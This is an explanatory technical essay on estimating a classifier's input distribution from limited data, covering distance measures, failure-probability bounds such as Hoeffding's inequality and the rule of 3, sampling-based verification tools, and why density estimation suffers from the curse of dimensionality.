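# Estimating a neural network's input distribution from limited training data, and what the errors do to robustness claims

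## The input distribution and the robustness claims that depend on it

A neural network classifier takes an array of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. Engineers who want to rely on a classifier usually quote a figure for it, such as the percentage of images it labels correctly (say 95%) or the percentage it still labels correctly when someone slightly alters every pixel (say 60%). Both figures are averages over inputs, so they depend on how often each input occurs. The network's input distribution is the probability distribution that describes these frequencies. Engineers never observe it directly, so they must infer what they need to know about it from a finite sample of recorded inputs.

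### What a network accepts and what it receives

The input domain is the set of all arrays that the network accepts. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) rescales each input coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, so the domain becomes a cube with one dimension per coordinate. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, which gives 3,072 coordinates. Most points in that cube are coloured static that no camera would record, yet the network assigns each of them a label. The input distribution is defined on the same cube but puts nearly all of its probability on recognisable images.

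Two input distributions matter in practice. The training distribution is the one the training data are drawn from. The operational profile, a term from software engineering, is the distribution of inputs the system receives in actual use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the two differ because developers normally balance the training data across categories. They want good performance on every category and may not yet know how customers will use the product. For road perception, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) adds that camera positions and angles vary between vehicle variants. It also warns that testers will want to add rare dangerous scenes to a test set, but doing so makes those scenes more frequent than they are on the road, so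 the error rate on the test set no longer estimates the error rate on the road.

The sample is sparse whichever of the two an engineer wants to know. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each. Suppose we split each coordinate's range at its midpoint, so that a value counts only as dark or bright. One coordinate gives two cells, two give four, and sixteen give 65,536, which is more than the number of images. All 3,072 coordinates give 2^3072 cells, a number with 925 digits, and the training set can occupy at most 50,000 of them.

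The count does not prove that estimation is hopeless, because the great majority of those cells contain only static and should have a probability close to zero. But an empty cell looks the same whether real images never fall there or this sample happened to miss it. Huang and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to expect a trained network to do well on new inputs close to its training data, but not on inputs with no training data nearby.

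### Distributions and the distances between them

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every event, where an event is a set of inputs. When the inputs vary continuously, one usually describes the distribution by a density, a function p whose integral over a region is the probability of that region. Density values are not probabilities, since they can exceed 1 and any single input has probability zero. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the part of the domain where it places any probability (formally, the smallest closed set with probability 1).

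The empirical distribution gives each of the n sampled inputs probability 1/n and every other input zero. It is the only distribution the engineer has, and anything smoother comes from a model fitted to the sample. The textbook *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) uses "data distribution" for the unknown source of the samples and "model distribution" for the one whose parameters a learning algorithm adjusts. It describes learning as making the model distribution more like the data distribution. The textbook warns against using one symbol for both, a habit that makes it easy to forget which one a calculation used.

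"More like" needs a measure, and three are in common use. Write P for the true distribution and Q for the estimate.

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For discrete distributions it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x. It runs from 0 to 1.
- KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected log ratio of the true density to the estimated one, under the true distribution. In the discrete case it is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It becomes infinite as soon as Q gives zero to something that P does not, and swapping P and Q changes its value.
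- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the other two, it depends on how far apart the inputs are.

The three can disagree badly, as a small example shows. Suppose a sensor returns only 0, 1 or 10, with true probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Three engineers each estimate these probabilities.

| Estimate | Probabilities of 0, 1, 10 | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein |
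|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.09 |
| B | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50, 0.39, 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A different estimate is worst under each measure. Estimate A misplaces only one hundredth of the probability, but its KL divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to an event that can occur. Estimate B misplaces the most probability, nearly a third, but the transport distance is small because that mass moves only from 1 to 0. Estimate C moves a tenth of the mass from 1 to 10, which gives the largest transport distance, 0.10 × 9 = 0.90. Saying that a learned distribution is "close" to the true one therefore means little without a stated distance measure.

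The empirical distribution is an extreme case of the same disagreement. If the true distribution has a density, the n sampled points together have probability zero under the true distribution and probability one under the empirical distribution. The total variation distance is therefore 1, its maximum, however large the sample, and the KL divergence is infinite. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects that the sampled points lie near where new ones will fall.

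### Three kinds of robustness claim

In this literature, robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision. Robustness claims differ in which inputs they cover.

A network is locally robust at an input x if every array within a radius ε of x receives the same label as x. A verification tool can sometimes prove this, or refute it by producing an adversarial example, an altered input within the radius that gets another label. A softer version measures the share of altered inputs that keep the label. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, prefer this measure, arguing that every application tolerates some risk and that a yes or no answer doesn't show whether adversarial examples are common or extremely rare. Unlike the strict version, the share depends on a distribution,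 because somebody has to decide how inputs vary within the radius. Zhao and colleagues assume that they vary uniformly, and say that a real case would have to justify this assumption.

A claim over the whole domain makes the same guarantee around every array that the network accepts. Only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. If we move in a straight line between two inputs with different labels, in steps shorter than ε, the label must change between one step and the next, and the input just before the change is not robust. Other properties make sense over the whole domain, such as the fairness requirement that two inputs which differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same output. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) object in *VeriFlow* that even this check includes noise inputs that never occur, where a violation may be of no interest. They propose restricting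 the check to a region where a learned density is high. This makes the property worth checking, but the result then depends on an estimated distribution.

The remaining kind of claim averages over the input distribution. Robust accuracy is the probability that an input is classified correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. It therefore depends on correctness as well as stability. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. Its robust accuracy is the proportion of dogs among the inputs. According to Dong and colleagues, the usual network-wide measures average local results over regions around the training data, so they are averages under the empirical distribution of the training set. Applying them to the system in use requires a further inference from those images to the operational profile.

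### Failure probability as a weighted sum

Reliability engineers write the averaged claim as an integral. Let F(x) equal 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 if it does not, and let p be the density of the operational profile. The failure probability is

λ = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx,

taken over the whole input domain. Dong and colleagues give it a frequency reading: λ is the proportion of failures that one would approach by drawing inputs independently from the profile for ever. When the inputs are discrete the integral becomes a sum, with p(x) now the actual probability that x comes next. That is the form in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which equates it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. To get the robust version, one sets F(x) to 1 whenever some perturbation of x up to size ε leads to a wrong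 label. The integral is then one minus the robust accuracy.

The formula separates F and p, which a single percentage combines. Once each input has a settled correct label, the network alone determines F, and the users determine p. In the sensor example, a network that fails only on the reading 10 has a true failure probability of 1%. Estimate A gives zero and estimate C gives 11%. Estimate B is the worst of the three by total variation, but it gives exactly 1% because all its errors are on readings that the network handles correctly.

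The failure rate of ordinary software also depends on the inputs it receives. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would spare users 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would spare them 0.2. Two people who run the same program can also have different failure rates, because one of them more often uses inputs that trigger a fault. Zhao also cites test results for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first set four times in five would see about 84% correct answers, and a user of the same model with the opposite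 mix would see about 62%.

The integral is hard to evaluate for an image classifier. Zhao and colleagues divide the domain into small cells and estimate both factors in each. They list building an accurate operational profile in a high-dimensional input space as an open problem.

### Whether there is a true distribution to estimate

All of this assumes that p exists, which is not obvious for road images. Willers and colleagues observe that even a perfectly trained network would face a changing input distribution, because manufacturers keep releasing vehicles that look different from the old ones. If the distribution changes between March and October, it is unclear which version the integral refers to.

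Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that true data-generating distributions exist. They focus on predictions about people, and grant that the idea is a useful idealisation for very stable systems such as gambling devices. They argue that the supposedly true distribution depends on choices that nobody states, above all the choice of population and years. They trained some income-prediction models on US census data from 2017 alone and others on data from 2014 to 2017, then compared their predictions for 2018 in the four largest states. For their carefully tuned models, around 10% of people received predictions that differed by at least 10% between the two training periods. They also argue that a "true" probability for a very specific group can be an accident of counting. If only three people in the whole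 population share an exact combination of attributes, and two of them defaulted on a loan, the group's "true" default probability is two thirds, but nobody should want to learn that number.

The usual reply is to define the distribution by stating the use, the place and the period. Willers and colleagues ask developers to specify the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, including road types, weather and objects, and then to verify how often each variation appears in the data. Zhao's template for a reliability claim likewise includes a population of users, a version of the service, a unit of use, a failure criterion, a window of validity and the changes that would end that validity. For example, the frames that the front cameras of one delivery fleet will record in one city during one year form a finite list. Drawing a frame from that list at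 random defines a definite distribution, and calling it the "true" distribution means only that its frames come from the list.

This reply rightly concedes much of the objection. The distribution is chosen, and a different choice gives a different λ. Höltgen and Williamson themselves recommend reasoning about finite populations, and they show that a classical guarantee of learning theory still holds there. If the sample is large enough and the class of models is limited, the error rate on the sample is close to the error rate on the rest of the population for all but a small fraction of the possible samples. But under any definition, part of the fleet's year is still in the future, so the frames recorded by June are not a random draw from the whole list. Treating them as one assumes that the city will change little by December.

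The objection also weakens claims about the density more than claims about the average. At full resolution practically every frame in the list is unique, so the density at a particular image depends on how a modeller smooths between scattered points, and different modellers will do this differently. The proportion of frames on which the network fails can be counted from the list without choosing a density model. Höltgen and Williamson's experiment is consistent with this, since the choice of training years changed many individual predictions but hardly affected the models' overall accuracy.

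## What a test sample can establish without estimating the distribution

An engineer can estimate λ, the failure probability, without labeling every frame that a delivery fleet records in a year. The engineer draws frames at random, asks people to label them, and calculates the proportion that the network gets wrong. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of frames drawn, not the number of pixels in each, so the empty cells that make the density hard to estimate don't affect it.

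### The margin around a measured failure rate

If the engineer draws frames independently from the operational profile, the values of F(x), which are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, behave like tosses of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability λ. Two profiles with very different densities but the same λ would give statistically identical tosses, so the engineer has to estimate only λ, not the whole function p.

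Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the probability that a sum of independent random variables exceeds its mean by a given amount, when each variable has a limited range. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a version that covers errors in both directions. For n variables between 0 and 1, dividing the sum by n turns it into

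P(|λ̂ − λ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²),

where λ̂ is the proportion of failures in the sample and t is the margin of error. For 95% confidence we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a network fails on 500 of 10,000 fresh test inputs, we can put its true failure rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. The 95% describes the procedure: at most one test set in twenty would produce an interval that misses the true rate.

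The formula does not include the number of coordinates, so the calculation is the same for 3,072 coordinates as for three million. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tests.

Robust accuracy for a fixed network is also an average of zeros and ones, so 10,000 inputs again estimate it to within 1.4 points. The robust version of F(x) is harder to determine for each input, because an attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Suppose an attack succeeds on 3,500 of 10,000 images, a verifier proves the network correct and robust on another 6,000, and 500 remain undecided. The robust accuracy on the sample is between 60% and 65%. Adding the margin at both ends gives 58.6% to 66.4% for the operational profile. More images would narrow the margin, but only a better attack or verifier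 would close the five-point gap.

The softer measure of robustness, the share of altered inputs that keep the correct label, has an average that is easier to estimate. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, calls this measure probabilistic robustness and defines it for a stated distribution of perturbations. To estimate its average over the profile, an engineer needs only one random perturbation per test image. The image-perturbation pairs are independent draws, and each either keeps the correct label or loses it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly.

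### When no test fails

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of λ, and this generality makes it wasteful when failures are rare. If a network passes all 10,000 tests, the inequality still allows a failure rate of 1.4%, although a network that bad would have been expected to fail about 140 times. A direct calculation does much better. If the true rate is λ, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is

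(1 − λ)ⁿ ≤ exp(−λn).

The right-hand side equals 0.05 when λn = ln 20, which is about 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test set in twenty would have no failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

Drug-safety analysts call this the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators require its use when a particular side effect never appeared in a drug's trials. The drug may still cause the side effect, and 3/n gives an upper limit on the risk.

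The two bounds require very different amounts of testing:

| Failure rate or margin | Tests for a Hoeffding margin of this size | Failure-free tests for a rate below this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18,445 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 million | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 184 million | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.8 trillion | about 3 million |

The last column assumes that the network fails no tests. A single failure raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one in a million would then need about 4.7 million tests. Labelling even three million images at ten seconds each takes more than 8,000 hours. If the network fails and the engineer retrains it, the count starts again with new images.

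Software engineers met this limit long before neural networks were common in safety-critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software, and that reliability growth models do not remove the problem. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the reliability levels that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion tests, for example, requires three billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test a second.

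### Verification by sampling

Quantitative verification tools automate this kind of reasoning. A conventional verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, while a quantitative one estimates how much of the region violates it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that does this by sampling. It runs the network on inputs that it draws independently and doesn't need access to the network's weights.

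The user chooses a threshold (say 10%), a tolerance (0.1%) and a permitted probability of error (1%). If the true share of violations is at or below 10%, PROVERO should return "yes" with probability at least 99%. If the share is above 10.1%, it should return "no" with probability at least 99%. There is no guarantee between the two values. Estimating the share directly to this precision would take over 55 million samples by the standard bound that Baluta and colleagues use, which is related to Hoeffding's.

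PROVERO avoids drawing most of these samples by trying easy comparisons first. If the true share is 30%, a small sample is enough to show that it is well above the 10% threshold. The tool starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold and tests whether the share lies beyond them. It stops if a test is conclusive, and otherwise halves the intervals and draws again. Each test can give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides the permitted 1% chance of error among the maximum number of tests it might run. It needs 4,246 samples in the 30% example, but it saves none when the true share is very close to the threshold.

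Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and five trained on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. It returned a yes or no answer within the time limit on more than 95% of the MNIST cases and more than 98% of the ImageNet cases. ERAN, a conventional verifier, ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks. At one strict setting on MNIST, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image, 687 times fewer than direct estimation.

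An input can have a low share of adversarial examples around it and still have one close by. Baluta and colleagues draw two classifiers that the two measures, share and distance, rank in opposite order. In their experiments, though, the measures mostly agreed. They compared the largest radius at which PROVERO could certify a share below about one in a thousand with the smallest perturbation that a standard attack needed, and found an average correlation of 0.86.

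The samples in these experiments come from a uniform distribution around each test image. Independent samples are therefore easy to draw, but each result applies only to one image under an assumed kind of noise. PROVERO could also test a claim about the operational profile, but someone would have to supply independent, labelled inputs from that profile because the tool cannot.

The *SAVER* toolbox (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the choice of distribution to the user. It reduces each network output to one number, the signed distance to the edge of a safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. It then applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which has the same right-hand side as Hoeffding's but covers the whole distribution of that number at once. A single set of samples can therefore be used to estimate both how often the output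 is safe and how far the safe set would have to grow to contain, say, 90% of outputs. For a margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, SAVER needs 38,005 samples.

One of its examples simulates a small aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. After 100 metres, the aircraft had to be within one metre of the centreline in at least 90% of runs, despite random noise on every pixel. The system did not meet this requirement in 381 simulated runs, which took two hours. Containing 90% of those runs required a limit of 1.9 metres. But 381 runs give a margin of ten percentage points, so the guarantee at 1.9 metres covers only 80% of future runs. A second method in the toolbox widens the limit until it contains every sampled run, much as the zero-failure bound uses a test set with no failures. This method needed only 126 runs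 to support a guarantee for 90% of future runs, but at a wider limit of 2.25 metres.

### What the bounds assume

Independent draws are harder to get from a camera than from a simulator. Ten thousand consecutive frames at 30 frames a second cover less than six minutes of driving, and if the network misclassifies a lorry in one frame, it will probably misclassify it in the next. Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 100 drives of 100 frames each, and the network fails on either all the frames of a drive or none. The engineer then has only 100 independent tests, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 14. The draws must also come from the operational profile, because a class-balanced benchmark gives a precise failure rate for a mix of inputs that users may never send.

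For a test sample to predict how often a network will fail, the inputs the network receives in use must also be drawn at random rather than chosen by an attacker. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Robust accuracy partly covers this case because it lets an attacker choose the perturbation, but it still assumes that the original image is drawn at random.

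Wrong labels limit how accurately a test can measure the failure rate, however large the sample. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the measured rate can be off by up to one percentage point. This hardly matters for a network that fails 20% of the time, but the test can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a million unless people check the labels far more carefully. Labels produced by another network are a particular worry, because when both networks make the same mistake, the test counts it as a success.

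The engineer must fix the network before looking at the test results, because choosing the best of k networks on the same test set favours one that got lucky. If the list of networks is fixed in advance, we can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them, which changes the margin to √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 networks, the margin is 2.3 points. This correction does not cover an engineer who changes the network after each result, because the list would then have to include every network that different results would have led to. If the network trains on the test images themselves, a perfect score shows only that it has memorised them. The same caution applies to robustness figures. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs designed to fool it, overfitted badly.

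### Tasks that need the distribution itself

A company that moves its fleet to a city with much more night driving will want to know the new failure rate. If only the share of night frames changes, the engineer can reweight the day and night failure rates, as in the GPT-4o example. If the streets and weather also differ in ways that no category captures, the engineer must either draw a new labelled sample or weight each old test by how much more or less often such an input occurs in the new city. The second option, importance weighting, requires the ratio of the two cities' input densities.

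Failures too rare to sample are another reason to want a density. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, warn that plain sampling may need impractically many draws to find unlikely violations, and suggest combining it with symbolic analysis of the network. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure, such as the network's largest output for a wrong class minus its output for the right one. The method draws 10,000 inputs, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy in many small random steps that never take its score below the lowest score kept, and repeats the selection. Each round restricts the inputs to a region one tenth as probable as the last, so six rounds reach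 failures that occur once in a million draws.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties to check. Conventional verification had already shown that 172 of them can be violated. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed eight of the rarest violations. Splitting found a violation for all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. However, the random steps in splitting have to respect the input distribution, and the standard way to ensure this is to compare the density at the new point with the density at the old one. Webb and colleagues knew the density because they had chosen a uniform distribution. For road images, somebody would have to estimate it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li,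 Chen and colleagues, 2026) also needs to be given an input distribution, from which it computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

A verifier that searches a whole region for violations needs a boundary that excludes meaningless images such as coloured static, and the test images alone cannot supply one. Abu Zaid and colleagues set this boundary with a learned density, and other verification work uses generative models. An engineer who has used up the test set also needs a model to produce new images, perhaps of a rare kind of junction in fog, if collecting them is too slow or dangerous.

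The remaining task is to detect unusual inputs after deployment. A failure rate below 3 in 10,000 is an average over the profile, so it cannot warn a driver when the current camera frame resembles nothing in the test set. A monitor that flags such frames needs a measure of how unusual each input is, and an estimated density is one obvious candidate.

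## Why the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension

An engineer needs a density to reweight old tests for a new city, find very rare failures or flag unusual camera frames. A density is much harder to estimate than a failure rate. The margin of error for a failure rate depends only on the number of tests, but the error of a density estimate also depends on d, the number of input coordinates. The sample size needed for a given accuracy usually grows exponentially with d. This is an example of the curse of dimensionality. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase for the exponential increase in volume that comes with extra dimensions. Similarly, if each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image is classed as dark or bright, the number of possible cells doubles with every coordinate.

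If the density varies smoothly, though, an estimator doesn't need a sample in every cell, because it can use nearby samples to estimate the density in empty cells.

### The kernel density estimator

A histogram estimates a density by dividing the domain into cells and counting the sampled inputs in each. The kernel density estimator replaces the fixed cells with a window centred on the input of interest. McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, describes it as a smooth generalisation of the histogram. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from a distribution with density p. The estimate at an input x is

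p̂(x) = (1 / nh^d) Σ K((Xᵢ − x) / h),

where the sum runs over the n samples. The kernel K is a fixed function with integral 1, such as the bell-shaped normal density, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the window. We can also picture the estimate as n small clouds, one around each sampled input, each holding probability 1/n. A larger h spreads the clouds out. Stretching a cloud by a factor h in every direction multiplies its volume by h^d, so dividing by h^d keeps the total probability at 1.

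The estimate has two sources of error. One is bias, the gap between the true density and the average estimate over all possible samples. That average is ∫ K(u) p(x + hu) du, which is the true density averaged over the window. It is too low at a peak and too high in a valley. To see by how much, suppose that p has bounded second derivatives and expand it around x:

p(x + hu) = p(x) + h (slope at x) · u + a remainder of at most a constant times h²|u|².

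If the kernel is symmetric, the slope term at u cancels the one at −u, so the bias is at most a constant times h². A density's smoothness, β, is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. A suitable kernel cancels every term below order β, so the bias is at most of order h^β and its square at most of order h^(2β).

The other source is variance, the extent to which the estimate changes from one sample to the next. The estimate is an average of n independent terms, each equal to h^(−d) K((Xᵢ − x)/h). The variance of one term is at most the expected value of its square, which is

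h^(−2d) ∫ K((y − x)/h)² p(y) dy = h^(−d) ∫ K(u)² p(x + hu) du.

If p is bounded and K² has a finite integral, the right-hand side is at most a constant times h^(−d). Averaging n independent terms divides the variance by n, so the variance of the estimate is at most of order 1/(nh^d). The expected number of samples in the window is proportional to nh^d, so the estimate is noisy when the window is nearly empty.

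Gregory (2025), in *Multivariate kernel density estimation*, a set of lecture slides, adds the two bounds:

expected squared error ≤ C₁ h^(2β) + C₂ / (nh^d),

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n or h. A narrower window reduces the first term but increases the second. The best choice makes them equal in order, which gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) and a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). The dimension does its damage through h^d. In one dimension, halving the bandwidth halves the expected number of samples in the window. In ten dimensions it divides that number by 1,024.

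### Sample sizes in high dimensions

The lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality* convert this formula into sample sizes. They take β = 2 and calculate how many samples would match the error bound that 100 samples give in one dimension. Setting n^(−4/(4+d)) equal to 100^(−4/5) gives n = 100^((4+d)/5):

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 100 | 251 | 631 | 1,585 | 3,981 | 10,000 | 25,119 | 63,096 |

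The number of samples needed exceeds the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at eight dimensions. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 dimensions, for which the same formula gives about 10^315 samples.

The figure of 10^315 illustrates exponential growth but is not an estimate of how many digit images MNIST would need, because it leaves out the constants. The full formula multiplies the sample size by the ratio of the constant in d dimensions to the constant in one, raised to the power (4+d)/4. For d = 784 that power is 197. If the constant is twice as large in 784 dimensions as in one, the requirement rises by a factor of about 10^59, and if it is half as large, the requirement falls by the same factor. A standard normal density also peaks at 0.4 in one dimension but at about 10^(−313) in 784, so an absolute error that is small in one dimension can be far larger than the density itself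 in 784.

We can avoid this problem by comparing sample sizes at a fixed dimension d, because the constants cancel. Halving the bound on the squared error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data. That is 2.4 times as much in one dimension and 2^769 times as much, a number with 232 digits, for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Doubling the size of CIFAR-10 would lower the bound by less than 0.1%.

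The usual formula also leaves out a factor of d^d, which is constant when d is fixed. McDonald let d grow with n, as it might in brain imaging. A brain scan can contain around 30,000 small volumes, which researchers average into between 20 and 200 regions, and they would like to use more regions as they collect more scans. He found that the best possible error (before squaring) is of order (d^d / n^β)^(1/(2β+d)). With the d^d factor included, the kernel estimator's error is certain to shrink to zero only if d grows slightly more slowly than the natural logarithm of n, which is about 11 when n is 50,000.

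### What the estimate looks like when samples are sparse

The bound on the expected squared error holds in any dimension, but in high dimensions an expected value can be a poor guide to what a typical sample gives. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, studied the case where n and d grow together with a fixed ratio of log n to d. In one simulation, they drew 164 points from a standard normal distribution in 51 dimensions, estimated the density at a random input, and repeated this for 100,000 samples. With a wide bandwidth of 3, the estimates clustered around their expected value on a logarithmic scale. With a bandwidth of 0.9, close to the best for mean squared error, the typical estimate was well below the expected value, because a few rare samples included a point unusually close to the input and their much higher estimates raised the average.

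Below a critical bandwidth, about 1.37 in this example, a handful of the nearest samples supply most of the sum in the kernel formula. Biroli and Mézard found that the bandwidth with the lowest KL divergence also falls in this range in the cases they analysed, so even a well-tuned kernel estimate depends mainly on the distances to the nearest few samples. Biroli and Mézard also point out that image datasets can easily have the low ratios of log n to d that they study. The ratio is 0.018 for 10,000 images in 500 dimensions and 0.0035 for CIFAR-10.

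Coverage also varies across the domain. If the neighbourhood of an input has probability q, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A sample of 50,000 will almost certainly include a neighbour of the input if q is one in a thousand, and almost certainly won't if q is one in a billion. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) shows that, for a simple kernel, the change from covered to uncovered regions becomes abrupt in high dimensions. The estimate approaches a local average of the true density in covered regions and is almost certainly zero in uncovered ones.

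Merger and Goldt also looked for this pattern in diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, such a model would reproduce a kernel estimate with a normal kernel. They trained real models on subsets of CIFAR-10 of increasing size. With very few training images, the models produced only copies of them. With more images, they produced a mixture of copies and new pictures, and the copies were mainly of isolated training images with no close neighbours. This matters for flagging unusual inputs, because a dataset can be large enough for common kinds of image but too small for rare ones.

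### Why no other estimator does better

To rule out the possibility that another method, such as a neural network, needs less data than a kernel estimate, statisticians fix a class of densities and consider every possible estimator. For each estimator, they find the density in the class that gives the largest expected error. The minimax rate is how fast this worst-case error shrinks for the best estimator as the number of samples n grows. The class has to be limited because, as McDonald notes, every estimator can do arbitrarily badly on a finite sample if any density is allowed, even in one dimension. Usually, the class is limited to densities with a given smoothness β.

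The proof builds many densities that differ only in fine detail. We start with a smooth density and divide the unit cube into ε^(−d) cells of side ε. In each cell we can add a bump that raises the density in one part and lowers it by the same amount in another, so the total probability stays at 1. A narrow bump has large derivatives unless it is low, so to keep β derivatives bounded, its height can be at most of order ε^β. Each cell can have its bump or not, which gives 2^(ε^(−d)) densities, all in the class.

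Suppose we want to learn from a sample which cells have bumps. In a cell with a bump, a share of order ε^β of the cell's probability has moved from one side to the other. Detecting this is like detecting that a coin is biased by ε^β. Hoeffding's margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses, so we need about ε^(−2β) samples in the cell. Samples in other cells do not help, because each bump is independent of the rest. So we need about ε^(−2β) samples in each of ε^(−d) cells, or ε^(−(2β+d)) in total.

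For example, if β = 2 and each cell has side 1/10, the bumps change the density by about 1%, so each cell needs about 10,000 samples. The total is 100,000 samples for the ten cells in one dimension and 10^14 for the ten billion cells in ten dimensions.

With fewer samples than this, any estimator does no better than chance in a fixed share of the cells. Each mistake gives an error of order ε^β in its cell, so the squared error over the whole cube is of order ε^(2β). With n samples, the smallest detectable bumps have ε of order n^(−1/(2β+d)). The squared error is therefore at least of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the same rate as for the kernel estimator.

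The rigorous version uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that no method can reliably pick the right density out of M candidates unless the data contain an amount of information comparable to log M. A theorem about error-correcting codes gives a family of densities in which any two differ in a fixed share of the cells, and the family is large enough that log M is still of order ε^(−d). KL divergence bounds the information in each sample. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) shows that if a density is at least η everywhere, its KL divergence from another density is at most 1/η times the integrated squared difference between them. For our bumps that is of order ε^(2β), so n samples contain information of order at most nε^(2β). If this is well below ε^(−d), no method can reliably identify the right density.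 An estimator with an error below half the distance between any two candidates would identify it, because only one candidate could be that close to the estimate, so no such estimator exists.

The proof allows any form of estimator and unlimited computing power, so it also applies to neural networks, as long as the network has only the n samples and the engineer assumes only smoothness. *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* (2026) applies the same idea to densities on the surface of a sphere and measures the largest error at any point. The exponent there contains d − 1 instead of d because a surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The rate depends on how many directions the data vary in, so faster rates are possible when the data have a low intrinsic dimension.

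### Estimating the score instead

Many image generators learn the score, which is the gradient of the log density, instead of the density itself. For a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean m, the score at x is m − x, which points back towards the mean. A model of the score doesn't have to make the total probability equal 1, and a generator can produce new samples by following the estimated score with some added noise. These properties don't imply that the score is easier to learn.

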